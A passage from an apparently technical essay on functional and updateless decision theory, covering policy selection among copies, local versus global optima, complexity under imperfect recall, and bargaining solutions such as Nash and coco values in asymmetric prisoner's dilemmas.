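The difficulty is more serious if the number has already affected the agent's beliefs. One natural definition counts as an observation only what the agent hasn't yet processed, and treats everything else as part of the agent. On that definition, the early announcement gives the copies different priors, $P_1$ and $P_2$. They then have different policy nodes, $\mathrm{POL}(\underline{P_1},\underline{G})$ and $\mathrm{POL}(\underline{P_2},\underline{G})$. Copy 1 can set its own node to "A on 1, B on 2", but copy 2 consults the other node, which stays as it was. The original problem has returned one level up. (A copy that conditioned on its number could still win in the earlier comparison, but only because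 both copies shared a policy node.)

Yudkowsky and Soares describe $x$ as an observation *history*, which makes a better definition possible. If the history includes everything Omega has told the agent, the order of the announcements doesn't matter. The prior $P$ is what the agent believed before Omega spoke, and both copies share it. A policy must then cover every number and every set of rules that Omega might have announced.

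Copies that have heard the same rules can leave those rules in the calculation, set aside only their numbers, and still do identical calculations. This is enough for coordination, though it doesn't make the agent fully updateless. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that keeps "the coin landed tails" in the calculation has no reason to pay.

An observation can also change what the agent wants. Suppose Omega will destroy copy 1 if the letters match and copy 2 if they differ. Before an agent looks at its number, all four policies are equally good, since each destroys exactly one copy. If each copy cares only about its own survival, then after they look, copy 1 wants the letters to differ and copy 2 wants them to match. Before looking, an agent has a reason to settle the policy, because its later self may work against its present goals. It may no longer care about that reason after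 it looks. Setting aside an observation can therefore mean going back to earlier values as well as earlier beliefs. The number game avoids this complication because both copies want the same outcome whatever their numbers.

### Objections that remain

Most of Schwarz's and MacAskill's objections still apply to the policy version, because they don't involve coordinating actions across different observations. Schwarz thinks it insane to refuse to pay a blackmailer \$1 when refusing means ruin, and the policy version still refuses if the blackmailer is a good enough predictor. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent can take a box with a bomb in it or pay \$100 for an empty one. The agent knows where the bomb is, but a predictor who almost never errs put it there only because she expected the agent to pay. The policy version, like the published formula, tells the agent to take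 the box with the bomb. MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, and a policy node presupposes that there is. Schwarz's worry about impossible suppositions remains too. With two observations and two actions, the agent has to consider three policies that its program doesn't return, whereas the one-action rule required only one such supposition.

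## Checking when separate choices suffice and what a full policy costs

A guard and an inmate who follow the policy version of FDT have only four policies to compare. An agent with more observations has far more policies. It can skip the comparison and choose its actions one at a time if the best action for each observation stays the same whatever it would do on the others.

### Locally and globally optimal policies

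Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B. Both get 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. This is a common-payoff game, meaning that the players always receive the same payoff as each other.

The best policy is "B on 1, B on 2". But starting from "A on 1, A on 2", changing the action for either number alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. A policy is locally optimal if changing its action for any single observation would not raise the payoff, and globally optimal if no other policy has a higher payoff. Both of these policies are locally optimal, but only "B on 1, B on 2" is globally optimal.

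The one-action rule can lead to either outcome, as in the two-button games that Slepnev and Demski discuss. A copy chooses A whenever it thinks the other copy is more than two-thirds likely to choose A.

A globally optimal policy is always locally optimal, because if one change could improve it, it would not be the best. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits this "obvious point" to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on the economics of teams. The one-action rule is therefore safe if the game has only one locally optimal policy and the copies have correct expectations about each other.

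Anyone with a table of policy values can look for local optima by comparing rows that differ in one action. In the guard–inmate dilemma with the original payoffs, defecting in both roles is worth −0.5. Switching to cooperation in one role raises the value to 0.5, so defecting in both isn't locally optimal. With the harsher payoffs, the same switch lowers the value to −1, so defecting in both is locally optimal and the one-action rule could get stuck there.

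### Agents without memory

Jessica Taylor proved a general result about local and global optimality, stated in the title of her post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. "UDT policy" here means a globally optimal policy. SIA is the self-indication assumption, a rule for assigning probabilities to where one might be.

A memoryless Cartesian environment has a set of states, including a starting state and final states that each have a utility. In every non-final state, the agent receives an observation and acts, and its action determines the probabilities of the next state. The agent remembers nothing, so its policy can depend only on the current observation, though it may randomise. Taylor assumes that the expected number of steps is finite.

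Copies in different roles fit this setting if they all value outcomes the same way. The modeller has them act one after another and gives later copies no information about what earlier ones did. Predictors also fit if they predict by running a copy of the agent.

Several states can produce the same observation $o$, so the agent has to weigh them. Let $N_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of times that an agent with policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ in one run. SIA makes the probability of being in $s$ proportional to $N_\pi(s)$. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected utility of taking action $a$ on this one visit and following $\pi$ afterwards. Causal reasoning then scores $a$ by

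$$\sum_{s\,:\,\mathrm{obs}(s)=o} N_\pi(s)\,Q_\pi(s,a).$$

A policy passes Taylor's test if, for every observation, each action it sometimes takes has the highest score. The agent asks whether it would like to depart from the policy this once, while following it on every other occasion.

To see why every globally optimal policy passes, suppose that the agent shifts a small probability $\varepsilon$ from action $a'$ to action $a$ whenever it observes $o$. A run might contain several occasions on which this makes a difference, but the chance of two such occasions is of order $\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the change in expected utility is therefore almost exactly

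$$\varepsilon \sum_{s\,:\,\mathrm{obs}(s)=o} N_\pi(s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,a)-Q_\pi(s,a')\big].$$

If the policy fails the test, this sum is positive for some pair of actions. A small enough shift then improves the policy, so it was not globally optimal. Counting visits gives the right weights because the shift can affect the outcome on each visit to a state.

The converse is false, because the argument covers only small shifts. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver passes two identical-looking exits and can't remember at either whether she has already passed one. Suppose that the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 2. If she drives on with probability $c$ at each exit, her expected payoff is

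$$U(c) = (1-c) + 0\cdot c(1-c) + 2c^2 = 1 - c + 2c^2.$$

"Always exit" passes Taylor's test even though it is worth 1 and "always drive on" is worth 2. A driver who plans always to exit must be at the first exit, since she never reaches the second. If she drove on just this once, she would exit at the next opportunity and get 0, so she prefers to exit now.

The full calculation also confirms the weighting. The driver visits the first exit once and the second $c$ times on average. Driving on beats exiting by $2c-1$ at the first exit and by 2 at the second. Weighting these differences by the average number of visits gives $(2c-1)+2c = 4c-1$, the slope of $U(c)$. The slope is zero at $c=\tfrac14$, so driving on a quarter of the time also passes the test, although its value of 0.875 is the lowest possible.

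An FDT driver avoids this problem, even under the one-action rule. Both exits give her the same observation, so a single variable controls what she does at each. She compares 1 for exiting with 2 for driving on, and drives on. A causal change to her action at one exit, with the other held fixed, doesn't improve on "always exit", but changing her action at both exits does.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these levels with one example. An agent chooses among L, C and R in one situation, which it may face twice, and between X and Y in another. If $l$, $r$ and $x$ are its probabilities of choosing L, R and X, its expected payoff is $5lrx + r(1-x)$.

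- The policy "C, then X" is worth 0. It passes the causal test, because reaching the payoff of 5 takes both an L and an R, and departing from C once can't supply both.
- The policy "R, then Y" is worth 1. The agent can't improve it by changing its whole behaviour in either situation alone.
- The best policy tosses a fair coin between L and R and then takes X, for $\tfrac54$. An agent that starts from "R, then Y" has to change its behaviour in both situations to reach it.

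An agent that changed its whole behaviour in the first situation would abandon "C, then X", because the coin between L and R is worth $\tfrac54$ there as well. Tewolde and colleagues link this stricter test to evidential decision theory. The test also seems right for the updateless one-action rule with separate variables, since the rule sets the output for one observation wherever it occurs. The two tests agree when no observation can occur twice in a run, as in the number game and the guard–inmate dilemma.

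Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, credit Taylor's theorem to earlier work by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, whose 1997 paper introduced the absent-minded driver. Piccione and Rubinstein called the visit-counting rule "consistency", and philosophers now often call it generalised thirding.

Cooper and colleagues also ask whether the theorem holds when a predictor doesn't simply run a copy of the agent. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem is 75% accurate. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and on tails simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent might then be in one of three places: the real room after heads, the real room after tails, or the simulation. Each has the same expected number of visits, so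 each gets probability one third. Taking one box gains \$1,000,000 in the simulation and loses \$1,000 in the real room, so even a CDT agent with these beliefs takes one box. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to any prediction that varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If the prediction changes abruptly as the policy varies, in some cases no reasonable weighting makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

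### When the choices don't interact

Taylor's theorem doesn't show when a local optimum is good enough. For that it helps to write out how the payoff depends on the agent's probabilities. With two observations, two actions for each, and no observation occurring twice in a run, the expected payoff always has the form

$$U = k + bp + cq + dpq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of taking some chosen action on each observation. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 gains $b + dq$. If $d$ is zero, the gain is $b$ whatever the agent does on the other observation, and it can make the two choices separately. To find $d$, take the policy that uses the chosen action on both observations and the one that uses it on neither, add their values, and subtract the values of the other two policies.

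Here is the gain from the first choice in games that have already come up, with $q$ as the probability of the same choice on the other observation:

| Game and choice | Gain | Does the agent need to know $q$? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard–inmate, milder payoffs: cooperate | $0.5$ | no |
| Guard–inmate, original payoffs: cooperate | $1+2q$ | no |
| Instruction game: obey | $175+150q$ | no |
| Guard–inmate, harsher payoffs: cooperate | $5q-0.5$ | yes |
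| Game paying 1 for A and 2 for B: choose B | $3q-1$ | yes |
| Number game: choose A | $10-20q$ | yes |

The top row meets a sufficient condition for choosing actions separately, given in *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on updateless agents with limited computing power. The condition is that expected utility is *affine* in the action probabilities, meaning that it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each probability, with no products or powers. Each action then has a fixed effect on the total, so the agent can maximise the total by maximising each part.

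The condition isn't necessary. In the second and third rows the choices interact, but the gain is positive for every $q$, so the agent still knows what to do. Separate choices can also suffice if only one choice has this property, as in the game with the guard's payoffs doubled, where the guard could work out the inmate's choice first.

With more observations, the agent has to check the gain from each choice against every combination of the other choices. It can ignore randomised combinations, because the gain takes its highest and lowest values at deterministic ones. But with $m$ observations there are $2^{m-1}$ deterministic combinations, half the number of policies. The check therefore saves little work unless the modeller knows something about the game's structure, for example that the payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on one choice.

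It is also easy to look for affineness in the wrong place. Diffractor's Surprise Game offers an agent a safe 0.5 or a fight with a monster. The agent gets 1 for fighting an unprepared monster and 0 for fighting a prepared one. The monster is prepared with probability $p$, which is also the probability that the agent picks the fight. Every probability in the description is affine in $p$, but the agent's expected utility isn't:

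$$U(p) = 0.5(1-p) + p(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.5p - p^2.$$

The agent wins only if it fights and the monster doesn't expect it to, and multiplying these two probabilities produces the $p^2$ term. The payoff peaks at $\tfrac{9}{16}$ when $p=\tfrac14$, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe and 0 for always fighting, so the best policy is to randomise.

An agent that took the monster's preparation as given would compare $1-p$ for fighting with 0.5 for safety. It would be indifferent only at $p=\tfrac12$, where its policy is worth 0.5. Taylor's weighting corrects this if the monster prepares by running one simulation of the agent. The real agent gains $0.5-p$ by fighting instead of choosing safety. A simulated agent that fights alerts the monster, which lowers the real agent's payoff by 1 if the real agent also fights, or by $p$ on average. The real and simulated agents each occur once, so the total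 gain from fighting is $0.5-2p$, which is zero at $p=\tfrac14$.

### The number of policies

When the choices do interact, the obvious method is to compare all the policies, and their number grows extremely fast. Suppose that an agent acts, sees a binary digit, and repeats this until it has seen ten digits. It makes its first choice before seeing anything, its second after one of two possible digits, its third after one of four pairs, and so on. The total number of decision points is

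$$1+2+4+\dots+512 = 2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023.$$

With two actions at each of the 1,023 decision points, there are $2^{1023}$ policies, or about $9\times10^{307}$. Five digits would give 31 decision points and roughly two billion policies, which a computer could still list. The agent makes only ten choices in any one run, so nearly all of a policy's instructions are for situations that don't arise.

Describing the problem is just as demanding. In Diffractor's most general setting, the probability of the next observation can depend on the agent's entire policy, including what it would have done elsewhere. By his rough count, a description needs about $2^{1035}$ numbers in the ten-digit case. If the probabilities are affine in the policy, about $2^{22}$ numbers (some four million) are enough.

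Ordinary planning is easier than the count suggests. If the world responds only to what the agent actually does, and the agent remembers what it has seen and done, it can start with the last choice and work backwards. Two actions and two observations in each of ten rounds give $4^{10}$ possible histories, about a million, and the agent can process each of them once. This method doesn't work when there is a predictor, because payoffs then depend on what the agent would do in other histories. It also doesn't work when copies of the agent act without seeing each other's observations.

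Computer scientists study the second difficulty as *imperfect recall*, where an agent lacks information that it had earlier. Tewolde and colleagues include the case of a single program running in several places at once. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether some policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP. The problem remains NP-hard even when no observation occurs twice in a run, the agent has two actions at each decision point, and no run takes more than four steps.

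*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) proves that the one-player problem stays NP-hard even when the answer only has to be accurate to within some fixed amount.

Finding a policy that merely passes Taylor's test may also be hard. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is at least as hard as any problem in a class called CLS. Problems in this class always have a solution, and repeated small improvements lead towards one, but no known method is fast in every case. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) shows that this holds even for games with two actions per observation and no repeated observations. The guard–inmate dilemma has both features, so simple games of its kind become hard when they have enough roles.

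These results concern the worst case, and a particular large game may be easy. For instance, step-by-step improvement would be easy if the game's expected utility were concave, because there would be no inferior local optima. The Surprise Game has none, since its payoff curve has a single peak. But *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) proves that checking for concavity is itself hard in games with imperfect recall.

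### Improving a policy step by step

Diffractor proposes that agents with limited computing power improve a reasonable policy instead of trying to find the best one. The agent starts with a guess about what it does in each situation. It estimates how its expected utility would change if it took some action slightly more often in its present situation, moves its guess in the better direction, and repeats. For a small enough change, any smooth payoff function is approximately affine, so the agent can treat its choices as separate for one step at a time. In the ten-digit case, a step that updates the entire policy takes 1,023 estimates instead of $2^{1023}$ comparisons.

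He also suggests a cruder method that needs only one estimate. The agent works out which action it would be best to take slightly more often, and takes it. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it thinks its probability of fighting is below a quarter, and otherwise plays safe. If its beliefs about itself are good, its estimate can't stay above or below a quarter for long, because its own behaviour would prove the estimate wrong. The estimate should hover around a quarter, and the agent will fight about that often. Diffractor relies here on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about what the agent's own program will do.

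A search that makes small improvements can end at a poor local optimum. In the game that pays 1 for A and 2 for B, suppose the search starts with the same probability of A for both numbers. If that probability is above two thirds, each small step raises it, and the search ends at "A on 1, A on 2". The absent-minded driver ends up always exiting if her starting probability of driving on is below a quarter. The guard and inmate with the harsher payoffs end up defecting if their starting probability of cooperating is below 0.1.

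The search has a different problem in the number game. If both numbers start with the same probability of A, each step moves both probabilities towards one half, where the expected payoff is \$5. There, changing either probability alone doesn't change the expected payoff, so the search stops. As with the one-action rule, a slight asymmetry between the copies is enough for the search to reach a winning policy.

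Emmons and colleagues analyse this with two self-driving taxis that have to serve two groups of passengers. The taxis earn 2 if they go to different places and 1 if they go to the same place. If both have to follow the same strategy, their best option is to toss a fair coin. Emmons and colleagues prove that in a common-payoff game, any local optimum among shared strategies is a Nash equilibrium, so neither taxi can improve the result alone. Their proof resembles Taylor's. If one player could improve the result by switching to another action, the team would also gain if every player became slightly more likely to take that action, with the shift so small that two players would almost never switch at once. But the two taxis can do better than the coin if they change together, with one going to one place more often and the other going to the other place more often.

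Agents that learn from experience can settle on the same policies. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies agents that estimate the value of each action from past rewards and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such an agent settles on a policy, every action it takes must be best given that policy. When the agent plays the A-or-B game against an opponent who follows the same policy, three policies meet this condition: always B, always A, and A with probability two thirds. The last is worth two thirds of a point, less than either of the others.

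Diffractor expects local optima to matter less in practice, since a space with very many dimensions usually offers some direction for improvement. That is plausible, but it rests on experience with other problems, and policies for copies in different roles may behave differently. Emmons and colleagues provide some evidence from common-payoff games they generated with two to five players and two to five actions. They ran each of two search methods ten times per game from random starting points. Because finding the true optimum is NP-hard, they compared the results with the best of all twenty attempts. A single run matched that best result up to 93% of the time in small games with random payoffs, but as little as 24% of the time in larger ones and in coordination games. The best of ten runs matched it at least 87% of the time.

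Restarting the search helps considerably, at least in small games, but copies that search separately have to restart from the same points. Suppose each copy in the A-or-B game picks one random starting probability between 0 and 1, uses it for both numbers, and improves from there. It reaches the policy with A one third of the time and the policy with B two thirds of the time. If the copies use the same random number, they always agree, and each expects $\tfrac13(1)+\tfrac23(2)=\tfrac53$. If they use independent random numbers, they disagree four times in nine and get nothing when they do. Each then expects $\tfrac19(1)+\tfrac49(2)=1$, the same as if they always chose A.

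## Deciding what to maximise when the players' interests differ

An agent that compares policies also needs a standard for ranking them. This need is easy to miss in the number game because the two copies always win the same amount, but the guard and the inmate can get different amounts. For their dilemma, the policy version ranked policies by expected payoff before the roles are drawn, when each copy is equally likely to get either role.

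The milder payoffs, which come from the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with 1 added for the guard, show how much depends on this choice:

| Policy | Guard gets | Inmate gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Defect as guard, cooperate as inmate | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cooperate as guard, defect as inmate | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Defect in both roles | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

With the original payoffs, copies that ranked the policies by their own role's payoff instead of the average both defected. They also both defect here. The guard picks "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate", expecting a payoff of 4, and the inmate picks the reverse, expecting 3. As a result, the guard gets 2 and the inmate gets 1.

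These copies go wrong differently from CDT twins. A CDT twin correctly expects the other to defect, whereas this guard expects 4 and gets 2. The guard evaluates each policy by supposing that both copies will follow it, but each copy's ranking of the policies depends on its role, so the shared procedure never produces one policy for both.

But the copies don't need exactly the same ranking. Suppose a copy puts weight $h$ on the guard's payoff and $1-h$ on the inmate's. Cooperating in both roles is then worth $2+h$, defecting only as guard $4h$, and defecting only as inmate $3-2h$. Mutual cooperation is best for any $h$ between one third and two thirds, so copies that each somewhat favour their own role will still cooperate.

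### When the best policy has a loser

Now raise the payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 5, again with 1 more for the guard (inmate's payoff first):

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 2, 3 | 0, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, 1 | 1, 2 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but one-sided defection now gives the copies an average of 3, whichever role defects, compared with 2.5 for mutual cooperation. The policy version therefore uses its tie-breaking rule to pick one of the two one-sided policies. The copy that cooperates then gets 1 less than it would if both defected.

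Different weights don't make mutual cooperation the best policy again. It beats defecting only as guard when $h$ is below 0.4 and defecting only as inmate when $h$ is above 0.6, so it never beats both. Small differences in weight also matter much more than before. Suppose the original agent has a 51% chance of becoming the guard, her clone has a 49% chance, and each knows whether it is the original or the clone. If each ranks policies by its own expected payoff before the draw, the original prefers "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate" to the reverse (3.06 against 2.96), and the clone prefers the reverse (3.04 against 2.94), so both defect if the original becomes the guard.

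If the draw for roles is even and the copies share a tie-breaking rule, they agree on a policy, say the one where the guard defects and the inmate cooperates. Once the inmate learns its role, it has to decide whether to follow the policy and get 0 or defect and get 1.

The argument for cooperating is the same as the argument for paying in counterfactual mugging. *another attempt to explain udt* says that an agent should think of itself as all its copies at once. The inmate should still count the guard's payoff, just as an agent who sees tails should still give weight to heads. Cooperating lowers the inmate's payoff by 1 and raises the guard's by 4. If the program's inmates backed out, each copy's expected payoff before the draw would have been 1.5 instead of 3.

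The analogy is imperfect, because the guard is a real second copy that benefits from the inmate's sacrifice. If the inmate cares about both copies equally, cooperating isn't really a sacrifice, since it raises their total from 3 to 6. If it cares only about its own future, "my payoff" meant the average over both roles before the draw and means the inmate's payoff afterwards. Under updateless reasoning, the inmate should still maximise the average, but it is harder to say why a copy that no longer has that goal should do so.

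The opposing view is that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that people would sometimes be better off irrational. In his example, Stormy can blackmail Donald over an indiscretion. If she does, Donald is better off paying her than exposing her, because exposing her would hurt him too. If she knew he would irrationally expose her anyway, she wouldn't try. On this view, the inmate can agree that it was good to belong to a cooperative program and still think cooperating now is a mistake.

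The policy formula can't settle this dispute, since it assumes the standpoint before the draw. It does show, as in the self-endorsement test, that an agent who expects the game tomorrow has a reason to commit to the one-sided policy today, even if she follows CDT. It doesn't follow that an inmate without such a commitment has a reason of its own to accept 0.

The agent can at least make the sacrifice less one-sided. Before the cloning, she can memorise a random digit that tells the copies which role will defect. A copy that knows its role but hasn't yet recalled the digit then expects 3.5 as guard or 2.5 as inmate, more than mutual cooperation would give it in that role. The temptation to back out returns only when the copy recalls the digit and learns that the other role will defect.

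### Players who never shared a starting point

Copies can maximise the average payoff across the two roles because each might have had either role. This reasoning doesn't apply to two people with different goals, one of whom has always been a guard and the other an inmate. They could still agree to maximise the average, but neither expects to get it.

They would also have to decide how to compare their payoffs. A utility function describes a player's choices equally well if every number in it is doubled. Doubling the guard's payoffs in the last game gives "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate" an average of 6, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation and 3.5 for defecting only as inmate. This breaks the tie, and the inmate now always loses. If the players were copies who valued outcomes in the same way, the doubling would mean that the guard really had more at stake, but between strangers it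 might only reflect the choice of units.

Different goals also cause a problem in FDT's graph, because FDT run with a different utility function is a separate variable. If the guard and the inmate have different goals, a policy node for one doesn't control the other. The modeller would have to add a node above both, representing a procedure that takes an agent's goals as an input, just as the policy version takes its role. Such a node is plausible if the players really do run one program with different goals. If they don't, a modeller who adds the node is assuming the cooperation that the graph is supposed to explain.

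Dai raised a similar doubt when he introduced UDT1.1, which he presented as a straightforward fix for agents with the same source code and preferences. He thought that agents who each pursue their own preferences while accounting for logical correlation might have no general way to reach a good and fair outcome. He suggested first specifying a fair way to merge preferences, then working out how to get agents to join. His evidence was that correlation had been too weak even for the number game, where the copies have the same preferences. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the policy version solves the number game by having the agent choose a policy instead of a single action. But that solution relies on both copies ranking the policies identically, which agents with different preferences don't do, so the doubt remains.

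Slepnev's *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* instead limits this kind of decision theory to games where all players have the same utility function, with a tentative extension to groups that can jointly secure the outcome each member likes best. No player in these games gains by cheating. Players in the prisoner's dilemma can, so each needs detailed proofs about the other's mind before it is safe to cooperate. Slepnev would leave that game to a theory of bargaining, though it worries him a little that his limit excludes even the perfectly symmetric version.

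The boundary is useful for strangers but awkward for FDT, whose simplest success is the symmetric prisoner's dilemma between copies. Whether the players fall inside it also depends on when they are described. Before the draw, the guard and the inmate have the same expected payoff under every policy, so they are inside the boundary. Afterwards they are outside it, although their programs haven't changed. The inmate who lost the draw faces the question of whether the standpoint before the draw still counts, and the boundary gives no answer for copies until somebody decides that question.

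### Two agents that each expect to go first

In *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, Demski uses the game of chicken to show that agents can also fail by assuming too much influence over each other. Two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 0 if both go straight and crash, and 2 if both swerve. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 1.

Demski's drivers use asymptotic decision theory, a design for agents that learn. Part of the agent works with a model of its situation that has a slot for a strategy. It tries different strategies in the slot and picks the one that does best. In the model that the agent learns for chicken, the other driver can see the strategy in the slot and respond to it, as if the agent had moved first. "Always go straight" does best in this model, because an opponent who sees it will swerve. But the opponent is the same kind of agent and chooses the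 same strategy, so they crash.

Demski thinks the fault lies in how the agent learns its model. The agent accepts any model that matches reality when it puts itself into the slot, then uses the most optimistic one. A model in which the other driver does whatever the agent does would also pass this test. Under that model, swerving would give 2 and going straight would give 0, so the drivers would swerve. The agent ignores it because the other model gives a payoff of 3.

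Demski proposes testing a model with the strategy that the agent finally selects. The agent expects a payoff of 3 from "Go straight" but would get 0, so it would have to discard the model that recommended that action. Demski calls his explanation sketchy and suspects the change would make the agent similar to another existing design.

The guard that ranks policies by its own payoff makes much the same mistake. It chooses for both roles and assumes that the inmate will follow the chosen policy. Demski's test would detect this, since the guard expects a payoff of 4 from that policy and gets 2. But the test wouldn't show which policy the guard and the inmate should choose together.

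### Superrationality and bargaining

The idea that similar reasoners should expect to choose alike is older than FDT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality in 1983. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a version of Hofstadter's game with 20 players who think very similarly and cannot communicate. Each can either add \$2 to everyone else's winnings or take \$5. A player always gains by taking the \$5, but if everyone takes it they get \$5 each, while if everyone gives they get \$38 each, so players who expect their choices to match should give.

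In *Superrational types*, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) define a superrational outcome as one where every player takes the same action and no other shared action is better for any of them. Every symmetric game has such an outcome; in chicken, it is both drivers swerving.

The definition can fail when the players' positions differ. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other prefers ballet. If both go to the boxing, the boxing fan gets 2 and the ballet fan gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if both go to the ballet, and each gets nothing if they separate. The two matching outcomes are best for different players, so neither is superrational. Randomising doesn't help. If both choose boxing with probability $p$, the boxing fan expects $1-2p+3p^2$ and the ballet fan expects $2-4p+3p^2$. Tohmé and Viglizzo say that these peak at one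 third and two thirds, but those are the lowest points. The boxing fan does best at $p=1$ and the ballet fan at $p=0$, so the players still disagree and Tohmé and Viglizzo's conclusion is correct.

Even when an asymmetric game has a superrational outcome, that outcome may be poor. In another of Tohmé and Viglizzo's examples, the only superrational outcome gives both players 1, although both would get 2 if one of them acted differently. Linked choices had the same problem in the number game. The players can reach the better outcome only with policies that let them act differently from each other.

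Bargaining theory is about which outcome the players should agree on, out of those they could reach together. They don't have to do the same thing to reach it. The best-known answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

In the game where defecting alone gives a player 5 or 6, we can take mutual defection, which gives the guard 2 and the inmate 1, as the fallback. The players can agree on a lottery in which the guard alone defects with probability $w$ and the inmate alone defects otherwise. The guard then expects $1+5w$ and the inmate $5-5w$, so their gains over the fallback are $5w-1$ and $4-5w$. These gains always add up to 3, so their product is largest when they are equal, at $w=\tfrac12$. The solution is therefore a fair coin, which gives the guard 3.5 and the inmate 2.5, the same as the memorised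 digit gave them. Doubling the guard's payoffs doubles its gain, and therefore the product, for every $w$, so the solution is still a fair coin.

The computer scientist Adam Kalai and the economist Ehud Kalai offer another way to get the same numbers. Their "coco value" splits a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, which is at most 3. In the competitive part, the guard receives half the difference between its original payoff and the inmate's, and the inmate loses the same amount. Both players defect there, so the guard gets 0.5 and the inmate gets -0.5. Adding the parts gives the guard 3.5 and the inmate 2.5. The players could reach these payoffs if only the guard defected and then paid the inmate 2.5 out of its 6. This requires a common currency, which the Nash solution doesn't, and the guard would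 prefer not to pay once it has received the 6.

Both methods assume that the players will keep their agreement. Copies can ensure this by running a program that uses one of these standards instead of the average. Strangers need some other means of enforcement. The Nash solution also depends on the fallback, which players can try to manipulate. If the guard could credibly threaten to reduce the inmate's fallback to 0 without reducing its own, the lottery would shift to $w=0.6$, and the players would expect 4 and 2.

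### Predictions and threats

Some proposals try to do without an agreement by letting the players know a great deal about each other. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, assumes that the players would predict each other correctly, and would act rationally, whatever either of them did. If the guard had chosen differently, the inmate would have known it. The method for finding the outcome works by elimination:

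1. For each action, find the worst payoff it could give the player.
2. Take the best of these worst cases, which is what the player can guarantee itself.
3. Delete every outcome that gives some player less than its guarantee.
4. Repeat, using only the outcomes that are left.

With the milder payoffs, defecting guarantees the guard 2 and the inmate 1. This eliminates both one-sided outcomes, since the lone cooperator gets only 1 as guard or 0 as inmate. In the second round, cooperating can lead only to mutual cooperation, so it guarantees the guard 3 and the inmate 2. Mutual defection gives both players less than this and is eliminated, leaving only mutual cooperation. The method doesn't use symmetry or average over roles.

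Fourny proves that at most one outcome survives elimination, and that any other outcome that is better for one player is worse for another. In one of his asymmetric games, the only Nash equilibrium gives the players payoffs of 5 and 6, while the outcome that survives elimination gives them 6 and 8.

The method uses only the order of each player's payoffs, so mutual cooperation still survives when the payoff for defecting alone rises from 3 to 5. No copy has to accept less than it could guarantee itself, and nobody has to compare the players' units. But because the method ignores the size of the payoffs, the players may give up a lot. If the payoff for defecting alone were 500 for the inmate and 501 for the guard, elimination would still leave them with 2 and 3, while using a shared fair coin to choose who defects alone would give them an expected 250 and 251. The coin isn't an option in Fourny's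 analysis, which considers only unrandomised choices.

Elimination can also leave no outcomes. In chicken, a driver can guarantee a payoff of 1 by swerving, which eliminates the crash because it pays less. Going straight then seems certain to earn 3, so each driver rejects any outcome that pays less, and no outcome pays 3 to both. The Battle of the Sexes also has no solution, even after small changes to remove ties between payoffs. Fourny reports that 9 million of 12 million games with three actions per player had a solution.

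(The number game has ties as well. If both copies add the same small amounts to the payoffs so that no two are equal, elimination can pick one of the winning outcomes. But if they add different amounts, they may pick different ones.)

Fourny points out that the reasoning only requires the players to believe his assumptions. That helps explain why some people cooperate, but is less reassuring for someone deciding what to do. If an inmate wrongly believes the guard can predict its choice, it will cooperate with a guard that defects, and get 0.

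Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, relies on threats instead. Her players can read each other's programs. A simple program for this setting cooperates with any program that begins with the same text and defects against all others. If both players use it, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching. But the same method also supports worse outcomes. Two programs that cooperate with each other only 10% of the time, and defect against any other program, are also in equilibrium, because a player who switched to a more cooperative program would be punished with defection.

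Kosoy tries to rule this out by limiting how far the threats can go. At the first level of her construction, each player chooses a rule, possibly randomised, for responding to the other's action. The players' behaviour must be consistent with both rules. She then looks for equilibria that survive small mistakes, where worse mistakes are much rarer than mild ones. For the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, she conjectures that both players end up with the rule "always cooperate in response to cooperation, and in response to defection cooperate with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$".

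If both players follow this rule and each cooperates with probability $c$, then

$$c = c + (1-c)\,\varepsilon,$$

which is true only when $c=1$. They therefore always cooperate. Without the $\varepsilon$, every value of $c$ would be consistent, and the rule wouldn't determine what they do.

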